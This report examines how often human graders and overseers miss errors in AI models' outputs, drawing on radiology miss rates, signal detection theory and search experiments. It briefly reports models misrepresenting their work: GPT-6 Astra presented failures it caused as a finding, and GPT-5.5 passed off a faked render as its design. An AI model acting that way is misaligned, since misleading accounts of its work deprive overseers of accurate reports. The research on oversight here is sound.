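# Who can catch a capable AI model's mistakes: evidence from expert and novice error detection

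## What graders do and how their misses are counted

AI developers depend on people to tell them when a model is wrong. During training, they pay people to compare or score the model's answers, then train it towards whatever those people preferred. Before release, they have people mark its work on tests. Once the model is in use, someone has to decide whether to merge the code it wrote or act on the diagnosis it gave.

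A grader is a person who judges whether a model's output is correct or good enough. An overseer is a person responsible for approving or stopping what a model does, and may rely on graders to do so. Both can overlook errors. In training, the model is rewarded for a missed error, which makes it more likely to repeat it. On a test, a missed error inflates the model's score. When the model is in use, the error reaches a patient, a client or a running program.

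Research on how well people catch AI models' errors is new. Radiologists and pathologists have counted their own misses for decades, and their terms and calculations apply to AI grading almost unchanged, though their miss rates apply less well.

### Where people grade models

A program can grade some answers without a human, by checking a sum or running code against tests. For the rest, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), developers mainly use two kinds of feedback in post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into a usable product. One is the preference label, for which a grader picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers combine many of these picks into a reward signal, a number that the model is then trained to raise. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *JudgmentBench* traces it to work by Ouyang and colleagues in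 2022.

The other kind is the rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) shows how much human judgement a rubric can involve. A clinician writes each criterion as a single claim about the ideal answer and weights it from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician checks that the criteria are medically defensible and looks for missing ones. An expert then marks each model's answer true or false on every criterion, and three AI models do the same. If at least two of the three disagree with the expert, the clinician reviews the mark and makes the final decision.

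Once a rubric exists, a model can apply it. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of scientific problem solving, GPT-5 scored answers to research questions against ten-point rubrics, and seven points counted as success. *Rubricon* (2026) also automated the writing of rubrics. It used the generated rubrics as rewards to train a small model on health questions, and kept expert-written rubrics to test whether the training had helped. Using models in these ways saves experts a great deal of time, but it also concentrates the risk. If a clinician writes a rubric that doesn't check for a dangerous omission, the clinician has in effect missed that omission in every answer later scored with it.

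On tests of professional work, people still do much of the marking. For *GDPval*, a test OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in the relevant occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work by models and human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This does not measure accuracy, because two graders can agree and both be wrong. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time.

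The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a gap between automated and human grading much larger than five points. The center tests models on freelance projects and asks human evaluators whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. It also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. For the newer Claude Opus 4.8, the automated judge passed 18.8% of projects, while the human evaluators passed 8.3%.

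After a model is released, grading its work becomes part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs or its use create risks. Its example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a specific patient. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. When an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, the overseer may have little to go on except the finished work.

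### Why the job is getting harder

A few years ago, anyone who knew the subject could easily spot many of the errors in model outputs, such as an invented citation or code that did not run. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026), who had used Anthropic's newest model, writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly of this sort and that this makes them harder to describe.

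Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI and scored the results on the rubrics the group would use for staff. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text each model could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have seemed plausible to a grader who read only the write-up, and catching the mistake required asking how the runs were set up. The best models met 65% of the rubric items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A month later the group tested six models, including two newer ones. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the employee standard.

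Checking at this level is slow. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, human experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models on 413 questions, or nearly ten hours per question.

Research mathematics is short of people who can check proofs, as well as the hours to check them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. To find such an error, a person or program has to follow the argument to the line where it fails, and for many of these problems only a small group of specialists can do that.

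### Who the graders are

Developers can choose among roughly four kinds of grader. One is the crowdworker, who does short tasks through an online platform and needs no particular training in the subject. Anthropic says in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it uses crowdworkers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

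A trained generalist knows the field but has not done the work at full depth. The graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026), for example, had finance degrees and two or three years of experience with financial data, but had mostly built templates and seldom a financial model from scratch. A finance analyst supervised them and checked their scorecards. A domain expert practises the relevant occupation, like the graders in *GDPval*. A subspecialist works on the exact kind of case at hand, such as a neuroradiologist for a brain scan or a mathematician who has published on the same conjecture.

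Graders tend to charge more per hour along this range, and fewer are available. It is harder to say whether accuracy also rises, and by how much, partly because employers rarely measure it. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, note that hospitals and researchers usually infer a radiologist's expertise from title, training and years of experience. AI developers rely on similar signs, none of which measures the share of errors a person would catch. OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a strong résumé, a video interview and a quiz from the professionals who wrote the tasks in *GDPval*.

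Overseers and graders come from similar pools. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

### Counting hits and misses

A grader looks at a model's output and either flags it as wrong or approves it. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and approving a wrong output is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and approving a correct output is a correct rejection (the grader has rightly rejected the idea that something is wrong).

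Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader reports, so it equals 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of error-free items that the grader passes. Prevalence is the share of items that contain an error, and it can be very low. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) puts it at three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast cancer screening.

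A hypothetical grader with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 outputs in each of two cases. In the first case 100 of the outputs are wrong, and in the second 10 are.

| | 100 wrong outputs | 10 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged (hits) | 70 | 7 |
| Wrong and approved (misses) | 30 | 3 |
| Correct but flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 99 |
| Correct and approved | 810 | 891 |
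| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 3.6% (30 of 840) | 0.3% (3 of 894) |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | 44% (70 of 160) | 7% (7 of 106) |

The grader has the same skill in both cases. In the first, its checking reduces the share of wrong outputs in use from 10% to 3.6%. In the second, an even smaller share of the approved outputs is wrong, but each flag is nearly worthless on its own. An overseer who investigates all 106 flagged outputs will find nothing wrong with 99 of them, and may well stop investigating.

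The share of correct verdicts would be a poor guide here. In the first case the grader judges 880 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, fewer than the 900 that someone would get right by approving everything without reading it.

The second column also generously assumes that the grader stays equally sensitive when errors become rare. In an experiment that Wolfe describes, radiologists' miss rate for cancers more than doubled when cancers were rare among the cases they read.

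All of these counts need a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as true when they score a grader. In medicine it may be a biopsy result. Often it is only the consensus of an expert panel, and Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. In ordinary practice, a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic, and nobody there learns of the miss. Graders of model outputs face the same difficulty. If the experts who set the standard overlook the same error as the grader, the miss is not counted.

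### Noticing an error and reporting it

A grader may have a high miss rate because they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they can tell them apart well but report only the cases that seem certain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes these two causes.

The theory starts from the idea that evidence is a matter of degree. Each output strikes a grader as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors are well hidden and some correct work looks odd. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), and it measures the ability to discriminate. The grader also has to settle on a level of suspicion above which to report an error. This is the criterion, c, and it measures willingness to report. Both follow from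 the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A positive c means the grader is reluctant to report a mistake, a negative c means the grader is inclined to report one, and a c of zero means the grader leans neither way.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they tell old faces from new equally well, even though their average scores are 84% and 74% correct. The scores differ because the second person is much readier to say yes, with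 a c of −1 against 0 for the first.

For the grader in the table, with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.4, meaning the grader is slightly reluctant to flag errors. Suppose the overseer asks this person to flag errors more readily, and c falls to zero while d′ stays the same. With 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, the grader now catches about 82 and misses 18, but false alarms rise from 90 to about 165. Instructions or incentives can change a criterion within the day, whereas raising a low d′ requires a different grader, more training or better tools. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to overseers who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

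The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspicious to the grader than a randomly chosen right one. The grader in the table has an AUC of about 0.90. Wixted points out that the AUC, unlike d′, does not depend on the bell-curve assumption, which real data often violate.

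Wolfe notes that psychologists often use "sensitivity" for d′, while doctors use it for the hit rate. The definition above is the medical one.

With preference labels, the grader picks the better of two answers and never has to set a criterion for how much suspicion is enough to call an answer wrong. Wixted recommends this kind of forced choice for that reason. But when both answers are wrong, a grader can correctly pick the better one and the training still rewards a wrong answer.

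### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

Waite and colleagues cite studies in which 60% to 80% of radiologists' interpretive errors were findings they failed to report, while faulty reasoning about a finding accounted for fewer. The sign of disease was usually visible on the image. A grader of text or code often has no such sign to look for. The error may be a step that does not follow from the one before, or a case that the program never handles, and the grader has to work through the argument to find it. Miss rates from radiology therefore mainly measure how well people spot visible signs, which is a somewhat different skill from checking an argument.

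Even when a model's output is a picture, a grader who only looks at it may miss mistakes. In an architectural project from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking view of a bathroom that it had faked with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and malformed, but only a grader who opened the project file could see that.

Errors are also harder to count. Wolfe observes that on a single cervical smear with thousands of cells, a reader can correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook another and wrongly mark a normal one. Medical researchers have special methods for such cases. A long report or a large code change raises the same problem. It can also have flaws of degree, such as a cluttered chart, that cannot be marked simply right or wrong.

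The most serious difference is that developers train a model to produce what past graders rewarded, whereas radiologists' past judgements have no effect on how a tumour looks. Errors that graders notice tend to become rarer with training, while errors they miss survive, and training may also make wrong answers more persuasive. A sensitivity measured on one model's outputs may therefore be too high for the next model, if its developers trained it on the verdicts of similar graders.

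## Miss rates in everyday radiology and what audits can show

Hospitals keep radiology images, so a second reader can check a scan years later for what the first reader missed. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that doctors in most other specialties can seldom revisit their decisions this way, so their errors have been studied less. AI developers could run the same kind of audit if they stored model outputs along with the graders' verdicts.

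### Garland and the 30% figure

The California radiologist L. Henry Garland began to publicise radiologists' errors in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). In *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959), he reported that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease and wrongly reported disease on about 2% of those that did not. They also contradicted their own earlier readings about 20% of the time. A well-known professor of radiology hoped Garland would drop the subject because it was so bad for morale. Other radiologists usually replied that they would do better in their everyday work.

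*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947), a tuberculosis study from the same period, shows how unstable such judgements were. It analysed the verdicts of five experts who had each read 1,256 chest films. One expert called 50 films positive and another called 100. When a third expert read the films again after two or three months, 22% of the films this expert now called positive had seemed clear on the first reading.

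The study was meant to test whether smaller, cheaper films were good enough for mass screening. Judged by that same expert's readings alone, the cheaper films seemed to have a miss rate of 24% to 30%, but most of those apparent misses came from the reader's own inconsistency. Yerushalmy had no independent way to know who was ill, so he counted people as positive if at least three of the five experts had called their full-size film positive, which gave 61 people. By this standard, the miss rate was 10% for each of the cheaper formats.

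Later authors differ on what Garland's result measured. Waite and colleagues give it as an error rate of 33% on abnormal films, measured against an expert consensus. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a 30% rate of disagreement between readers.

The figure has nevertheless held up as a rough average. In RSNA's *Human Error In Radiology*, the emergency radiologist Michael Bruno says that the error rate is the same as in 1949, although CT, MRI and other advances have transformed the field. Results from individual studies vary widely around that average. Among those Brady lists, one found that radiologists had missed 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays, and another found that they had missed 40%. In the first study, the typical missed tumour was 16 mm across, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days.

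### How 30% and 4% fit together

Audits of daily work find much lower error rates. Brady cites an average of 3% to 5% of all examinations. A test of Radpeer, a peer-review programme, covered more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists and found a rate of 3% to 3.5%. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, describes a children's radiology department that reviewed more than 477,000 cases from 2003 onwards and found 11,346 discrepancies, or 2.4%.

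The rates in these audits are shares of all examinations, while Garland's 30% is a share of the abnormal ones. Garland explained the difference with an example. Suppose 10 films out of 100 show disease, and a reader misses three of them and raises two false alarms. The reader has made errors on 5% of the films but has missed 30% of the patients with disease.

In general:

share of all examinations misread = (miss rate × share abnormal) + (false alarm rate × share normal)

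A miss rate of 33% produces an overall error rate of 4% if about one in eight examinations is abnormal and there are no false alarms. With Garland's 2% false alarm rate included, the overall error rate is 4% when only about one in fifteen is abnormal.

The two figures can therefore both be true, but they may not describe the same performance. If half of a department's examinations were abnormal, a 4% error rate would mean that radiologists missed at most 8% of abnormal cases. Either the daily cases would have to be much easier than the films in Garland's studies, or most of the misses would have to go undetected in the audit.

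The same caution applies to a claim that graders of model outputs are "96% accurate". The figure means little unless we know what share of the outputs were wrong.

### Misses in mammography

Breast cancer screening has better data than most of radiology because a missed cancer is usually found later. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US research network, matches mammograms with cancer registry records. If a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months, the consortium counts the reading as a miss.

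Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, used these records to study 2.3 million examinations from 2011 to 2018. About 458,000 used tomosynthesis, a newer technique that takes X-rays from several angles. Their counts for those examinations give error rates that range from 0.08% to 12.6%:

| What is counted | Number | Rate |
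|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, as a share of all cancers | 380 of 3,018 | 12.6% |
| Missed cancers, as a share of all examinations | 380 of 458,175 | 0.08% |
| False alarms, as a share of examinations without cancer | 35,565 of 455,157 | 7.8% |
| All wrong verdicts, as a share of all examinations | 35,945 of 458,175 | 7.8% |

Misses make up only about 1% of the wrong verdicts, so a clinic could halve or double its misses and the overall error rate in the last row would barely change.

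Most US estimates since the 1990s put the miss rate in mammography between 10% and 20%. In the consortium's data, it was 13.1% for 2007–2013. For 2011–2018, it was 12.4% with ordinary digital mammography and 12.6% with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that reduced false alarms but not misses. Estimates from elsewhere can be higher. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, gives a pooled sensitivity of 76% for both film and digital mammography, so readers missed about a quarter of cancers.

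According to AuntMinnie's *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows*, one group of researchers found that the sensitivity of screening mammography rose over time as radiologists called more women back for further tests. A greater readiness to report findings could explain part of that rise, but the researchers judged that the gain in sensitivity outweighed the extra false alarms.

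Recent studies differ on whether miss rates in mammography are rising. *False-Negative Screening and Diagnostic Mammograms* (2026) reports an increase in the National Mammography Database. That study covered 38.3 million examinations, according to Hall (2025) in *Large Mammography Study Examines Contributing Factors with Higher False-Negative Rates*. Kerlikowske, Sprague and Miglioretti (2026), in *Stable False-Negative Rates for Mammography in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium*, report no such increase in the consortium's records.

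Some of the difference may come from how each database identifies cancers. Onega and colleagues note that the National Mammography Database does not match its records with cancer registries. Its count of misses therefore depends on what clinics find out themselves and could rise because clinics are getting better at following up their patients, so the consortium's figures are a safer guide.

### Errors of perception and errors of interpretation

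Radiologists divide their errors into perceptual errors, in which the reader never notices the abnormality, and interpretive errors, in which the reader notices it but misjudges what it means. Brady puts the perceptual share of errors at 60% to 80%, as do Waite and colleagues, while Taylor puts it at 48% to 80%.

Auditors probably overstate the share of errors that are perceptual. Eye-tracking studies have found three ways radiologists overlook a lesion. They may never look at it, they may look too briefly to recognise it (less than about half a second to a second), or they may look long enough but dismiss it as harmless. The third is an error of judgement, but Waite and colleagues explain that auditors usually call all three perceptual because they seldom have eye-tracking data.

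Brady summarises a study in which Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors from eight years of case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of the errors, the radiologist had simply not reported a visible abnormality. Another 22% were due to satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. Faulty reasoning accounted for 9%, missed findings outside the main area of interest for 7%, and uncritical reliance on an earlier report for 6%.

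Sorantin and colleagues give 82% where Brady gives 42%, apparently because they divide by the 656 patients' cases instead of the 1,269 errors. Many cases involved more than one error.

A person grading a model's output might make a perceptual error by missing a wrong formula in a spreadsheet cell they never opened, or an invented reference in a long list they skimmed. They would make an interpretive error if they noticed the unanswered runs in GPT-6 Astra's experiment for Epoch AI but accepted the model's explanation of them, when the real cause was the token budget.

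A checklist that makes the grader open every cell might help them catch the wrong formula. It would help the grader who accepted the explanation much less, because that person needed to know how such experiments go wrong. A developer who wants to reduce misses should therefore find out which kind its graders make before paying for more time or more expertise.

### Reading volume, experience and specialisation

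*Accuracy of Screening Mammography Interpretation by Characteristics of Radiologists* (Barlow et al., 2004) covered 469,512 screening mammograms read by 124 US radiologists. Radiologists who read more than 1,000 mammograms a year caught a larger share of cancers than those who read fewer, but they also raised more false alarms. Radiologists with more years of experience missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Neither volume nor years of experience made a significant difference in accuracy once ROC analysis accounted for how willing radiologists were to report a possible cancer.

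Buist and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, studied 120 radiologists and 783,965 mammograms. The radiologists with the lowest volumes raised more false alarms, but sensitivity did not differ significantly with volume. Higher volume therefore went with fewer false alarms in this study and fewer misses in the other. Everyone in both studies was already a practising radiologist, so the results are weak evidence of how a radiologist would compare with a beginner.

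Even with this much data, it is hard to tell which radiologists are better. BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* covers 104 radiologists who each read mammograms that included at least 30 cancers. Sensitivity was 80.7% at the 10th percentile and 93.8% at the 90th, which looks like a threefold difference in miss rates.

But the exams each of these radiologists read included only about 70 cancers on average. If all of the radiologists had a true sensitivity of 87%, chance alone would produce a spread from roughly 82% to 92%. Much of the apparent difference in skill may therefore be due to chance. An AI developer who ranks graders by the errors they caught in a few dozen flawed outputs would have the same problem.

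According to Brady, specialist neuroradiologists who re-read brain and spine scans first reported by general radiologists found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. These figures measure disagreement between readers, which may differ from the general radiologists' error rate, so they may be weaker evidence for expertise than they first seem.

However, radiologists of similar standing also disagree often. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers second readings by peers separately from those by subspecialists. Among peers, three studies of CT scans after injuries found disagreements in 26% to 37% of cases, and a study of abdominal CT found them in 17%. Brady also describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital where three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major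 disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

A high discrepancy rate is therefore weak evidence that the second reader is better. Showing who was right would take an independent reference standard, such as a biopsy. Specialists make serious errors too. In a British study of cancer scans (Loughrey et al., 1999), a second specialist detected a serious error in 4 of the 124 cases that one of the study's specialists had reviewed.

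Many discrepancies also make no difference to the patient. In one of the injury studies, the second reading changed care in only 2.3% of cases, and in the abdominal CT study it changed treatment in 3%. These low rates matter when deciding whether a second reading is worth its cost.

### What audits leave out

An audit counts only the misses that somebody later discovers, and autopsies give some idea of how much can stay hidden. Brady cites a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care. In 16 of them, the autopsy revealed a major diagnosis that might have changed their treatment and prolonged their lives if doctors had known of it.

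Reviewers who already know the outcome tend to make the opposite mistake and count too many misses, because they know what to look for. In a 1993 study that Brady lists, radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms from women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

The same thing can happen when a developer reviews a model's failure. Once someone has pointed to the faulty line of a proof, it is hard to judge how visible the error was before. A fair audit would mix the flawed output with sound ones and give them all to graders who do not know which one is flawed.

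Hospitals are also hard to compare because patients are not assigned to radiologists at random. *False-Negative Screening and Diagnostic Mammograms* found that the odds of a missed cancer were 37% higher at academic facilities. These facilities may see harder cases or be better at learning of their own misses, so the difference does not show that their radiologists are less skilled.

Similar distortions can affect a subspecialist's second reading. Referral hospitals receive unusual patients, and the second reader may have later scans or test results that the first reader lacked. Likewise, if a company sends only its most difficult model outputs to its best graders, those graders may have a higher measured miss rate than the others.

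Researchers can avoid several of these problems by using cases whose diagnoses they already know. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into an urban hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, partly to test whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. The researchers could then count every miss among these cases without waiting for a later diagnosis.

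## Laboratory experiments on searching for errors

Audits measure how often people miss errors, but rarely show why. In a laboratory, researchers can take an image with a known lesion, change one thing about the image or the task, and see whether people still find the lesion. Such experiments have identified three situations in which people overlook things they could otherwise see: when they have just found something else, when what they are looking for is rare, and when they are looking for something different.

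### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that finding one abnormality seemed to make them miss others. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces the first explanation to Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967. Both thought that a radiologist who had found an abnormality felt satisfied that the image made sense and stopped looking too soon, which is where the name "satisfaction of search" comes from. Many psychologists doubt this explanation and prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". According to the review, such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

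An audit cannot prove that the first finding caused the miss, because the second lesion may have been harder to see. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) addressed this by taking images that showed a real lesion and making a second version of each with a simulated nodule (a small round spot) added elsewhere. Readers detected the real lesion less well when the nodule was there, and since the lesion was identical in both versions, the nodule had to be the cause. Most later experiments in radiology have used the same design.

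The group then tested whether readers stopped early. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), Berbaum and colleagues timed the readings, which typically lasted 46 seconds. Readers found the added nodules after 18 seconds on average and the real lesions after 25. They spent the same total time on images with one, two or no lesions. In an eye-tracking study, *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), readers spent about as long looking at the lesions they missed when the image had a nodule (7.80 seconds) as when it had none (7.45 seconds). Early stopping therefore fell out of favour as an explanation.

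Total time can mislead, though, because it includes the time a reader spends examining the nodule. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, cite a later chest CT study by Berbaum's group, in which readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan. The total hardly changed, even though readers spent less time searching for anything else.

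### Other explanations

One alternative explanation is that people who find one target start looking for more like it. In simulated baggage screening with close to 100 possible targets, searchers missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first in colour or category. They missed the fewest when the two were identical, but they still missed some, so this bias cannot fully explain the misses.

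Another explanation is that the first target uses up attention or working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. As evidence, Adamo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. People are also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first. But in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019) found that doing an extra memory task during the search made people no worse at finding the second target.

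The 2021 review tries to combine these accounts in the attentional template theory. An attentional template is the picture of a target that a person holds in mind while searching. According to the theory, whatever people have just found becomes their template. It takes up working memory, which leaves less attention for the rest of the image, and it draws the eyes to similar things. The template also fades, so people who keep searching should recover. The review calls the theory largely untested.

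The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people stop too early, they need a reason to keep searching. If finding one error biases them towards similar ones, someone else should look for the other kinds. If the first error occupies their mind, it might help to note it down and put it out of sight.

### Experts, novices and the second target

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 residents, fellows and radiologists who had breast imaging experience with 42 undergraduates who had none. Both groups searched computer-generated mammograms for up to two lesions, each either a mass or a calcification (a small calcium deposit). Every image with two lesions had two copies, each with one lesion removed.

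Overall, participants found 52.2% of single lesions but only 29.6% of second lesions. Experience made no difference to this drop, but it did affect which lesions people missed. After finding a first lesion, novices found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind and only 18.9% of those of the other kind. The experienced group found both at about the same rate, 29.4% and 29.8% respectively.

This is weak evidence that expertise gives no protection in daily work. The experienced group was no better than the undergraduates at finding single lesions either, and both groups had high false alarm rates (56% and 63%). The images were single slices that nobody could enlarge or adjust, and only seven of the participants mainly read breast images. A task that gives experts no advantage even at finding single lesions may not draw on the skills they use in a clinic.

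In the experiment that Hollingworth and colleagues published in August 2026, people searched photographs of forests and jungles, rather than medical images, for semi-transparent faces called "ghosts in the forest". A computer program placed some faces where they stood out and others where they blended in. As in Berbaum's design, each scene with two faces also existed in versions with one face removed, and no participant saw more than one version. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

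| | 60 novices | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faces found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Hard faces found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard faces found beside an easy one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time on a scene when people missed its only face, a hard one | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time on a scene when people found the easy face and missed the hard one | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Both groups missed more hard faces when the scene also contained an easy one, and both stopped searching earlier after finding the easy one. Among the novices, those who searched longer after finding a first face detected more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54) and showed a smaller drop in detection (a correlation of −0.32). This fits well with the explanation that people miss hard faces because they stop early, but it does not prove that making people search longer would help, since persistent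 people may differ in other ways.

The drop was larger for the radiologists, at 18.5 percentage points against 10.2, but the study had only 18 of the 40 radiologists the researchers wanted. Each saw just six scenes of each type, and together they found 74 of 108 hard faces in one condition and 54 of 108 in the other. About half were still residents. A programming error also prevented the researchers from subtracting the time radiologists spent reporting the easy face, though subtracting it would have made the difference in search time larger. Still, the result suggests that years of searching X-rays do not automatically protect people when they search something else. Experience checking colleagues' work may likewise not protect an expert who starts checking a model's.

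### Becker's correction for selection bias

The percentages in the table cover every scene that contained a hard face. Researchers often ask more narrowly how often people find the hard target after finding the easy one. In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed that the obvious method, keeping only the images on which people found the easy target first or found only that target, exaggerates the drop in how often people find the hard target and can produce a drop where none exists.

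This method discards every image on which people found the hard target first, and those tend to be cases where it happened to be easy to see. The single-target images still include such cases, so the comparison is unfair.

Becker and colleagues worked out what the biased measure would be if a first find had no effect at all. Let h be the share of hard targets that people find when these appear alone, and e the same share for easy targets. Let r be the share of double finds in which the easy target came first. If finding one target does not affect the other:

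- people find both targets, the easy one first, on h × e × r of the images
- people find only the easy target on e × (1 − h) of the images

The expected rate of finding the hard target after the easy one is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Since e appears in every term, it cancels:

expected rate = (h × r) ÷ (h × r + 1 − h)

For the novices in the 2026 experiment, h was 58.3%, e was 95.0% and r was 88.1%. Per 1,000 scenes with two faces, that gives:

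| Outcome | Expected if a first find has no effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both found, easy face first | 488 | 411 |
| Both found, hard face first | 66 | 56 |
| Only the easy face found | 396 | 483 |
| Only the hard face found | 29 | 14 |
| Neither found | 21 | 36 |
| Hard face found after the easy one | 55% (488 of 884) | 46% (411 of 894) |

Hollingworth and colleagues did the calculation person by person and found an expected rate of 55.4% and an observed rate of 46.2%, a drop of about nine points. Without this correction, they would have compared 46.2% with 58.3% and reported a drop of 12 points, about three of which would have been an artifact of the method. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%.

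The correction is small here because people nearly always found the easy face first. It matters more when the order varies. Becker and colleagues ran two experiments in which students searched for the letters T and O. They found a significant effect with the usual method, but not after the correction. In a third data set, from Adamo's group, the correction roughly halved the effect.

The formula is also easy to apply wrongly. The value of h has to come from images with a single target, but the 2021 review gives a version that takes it from images with two, where satisfaction of search has already lowered it. On the 2026 figures, that version gives an expected rate of 45%, just below the observed 46%, so satisfaction of search no longer shows up in the results.

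The same problem casts some doubt on the size of the drop in the virtual mammograms. Adamo and colleagues compared each second lesion with the same lesion on its own, which removes the bias only if a lesion's surroundings largely determine how hard it is to find. Surroundings mattered rather little in the simpler displays that Becker's group examined. Suppose two lesions are equally hard to find, people find each of them 52% of the time when it is alone, and chance decides which they notice. Even without satisfaction of search, people who found one lesion would go on to find the other only 35% of the time. Satisfaction of search would then account for only about 6 of the 22.6 points. The true figure is probably somewhere between 6 and 22.6.

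Anyone who measures how graders handle outputs with several errors faces the same choice of baseline. *Great expectations*, an experiment on the instructions people receive before a search, shows that this choice can change the conclusion. Groups with low and high expectations found both targets about equally often (56% and 53%), but they differed significantly in measured satisfaction of search, which also depends on how well people do when there is only one target.

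### Three ways to miss an error

Researchers use eye tracking to sort misses into three kinds. A miss is a search error if the eyes never reach the target, a recognition error if they rest on it too briefly, and a decision error if the person looks at it for long enough but dismisses it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who developed this scheme, recorded clinicians' eye movements as they looked for lung nodules. Wu and Wolfe (2019) report in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

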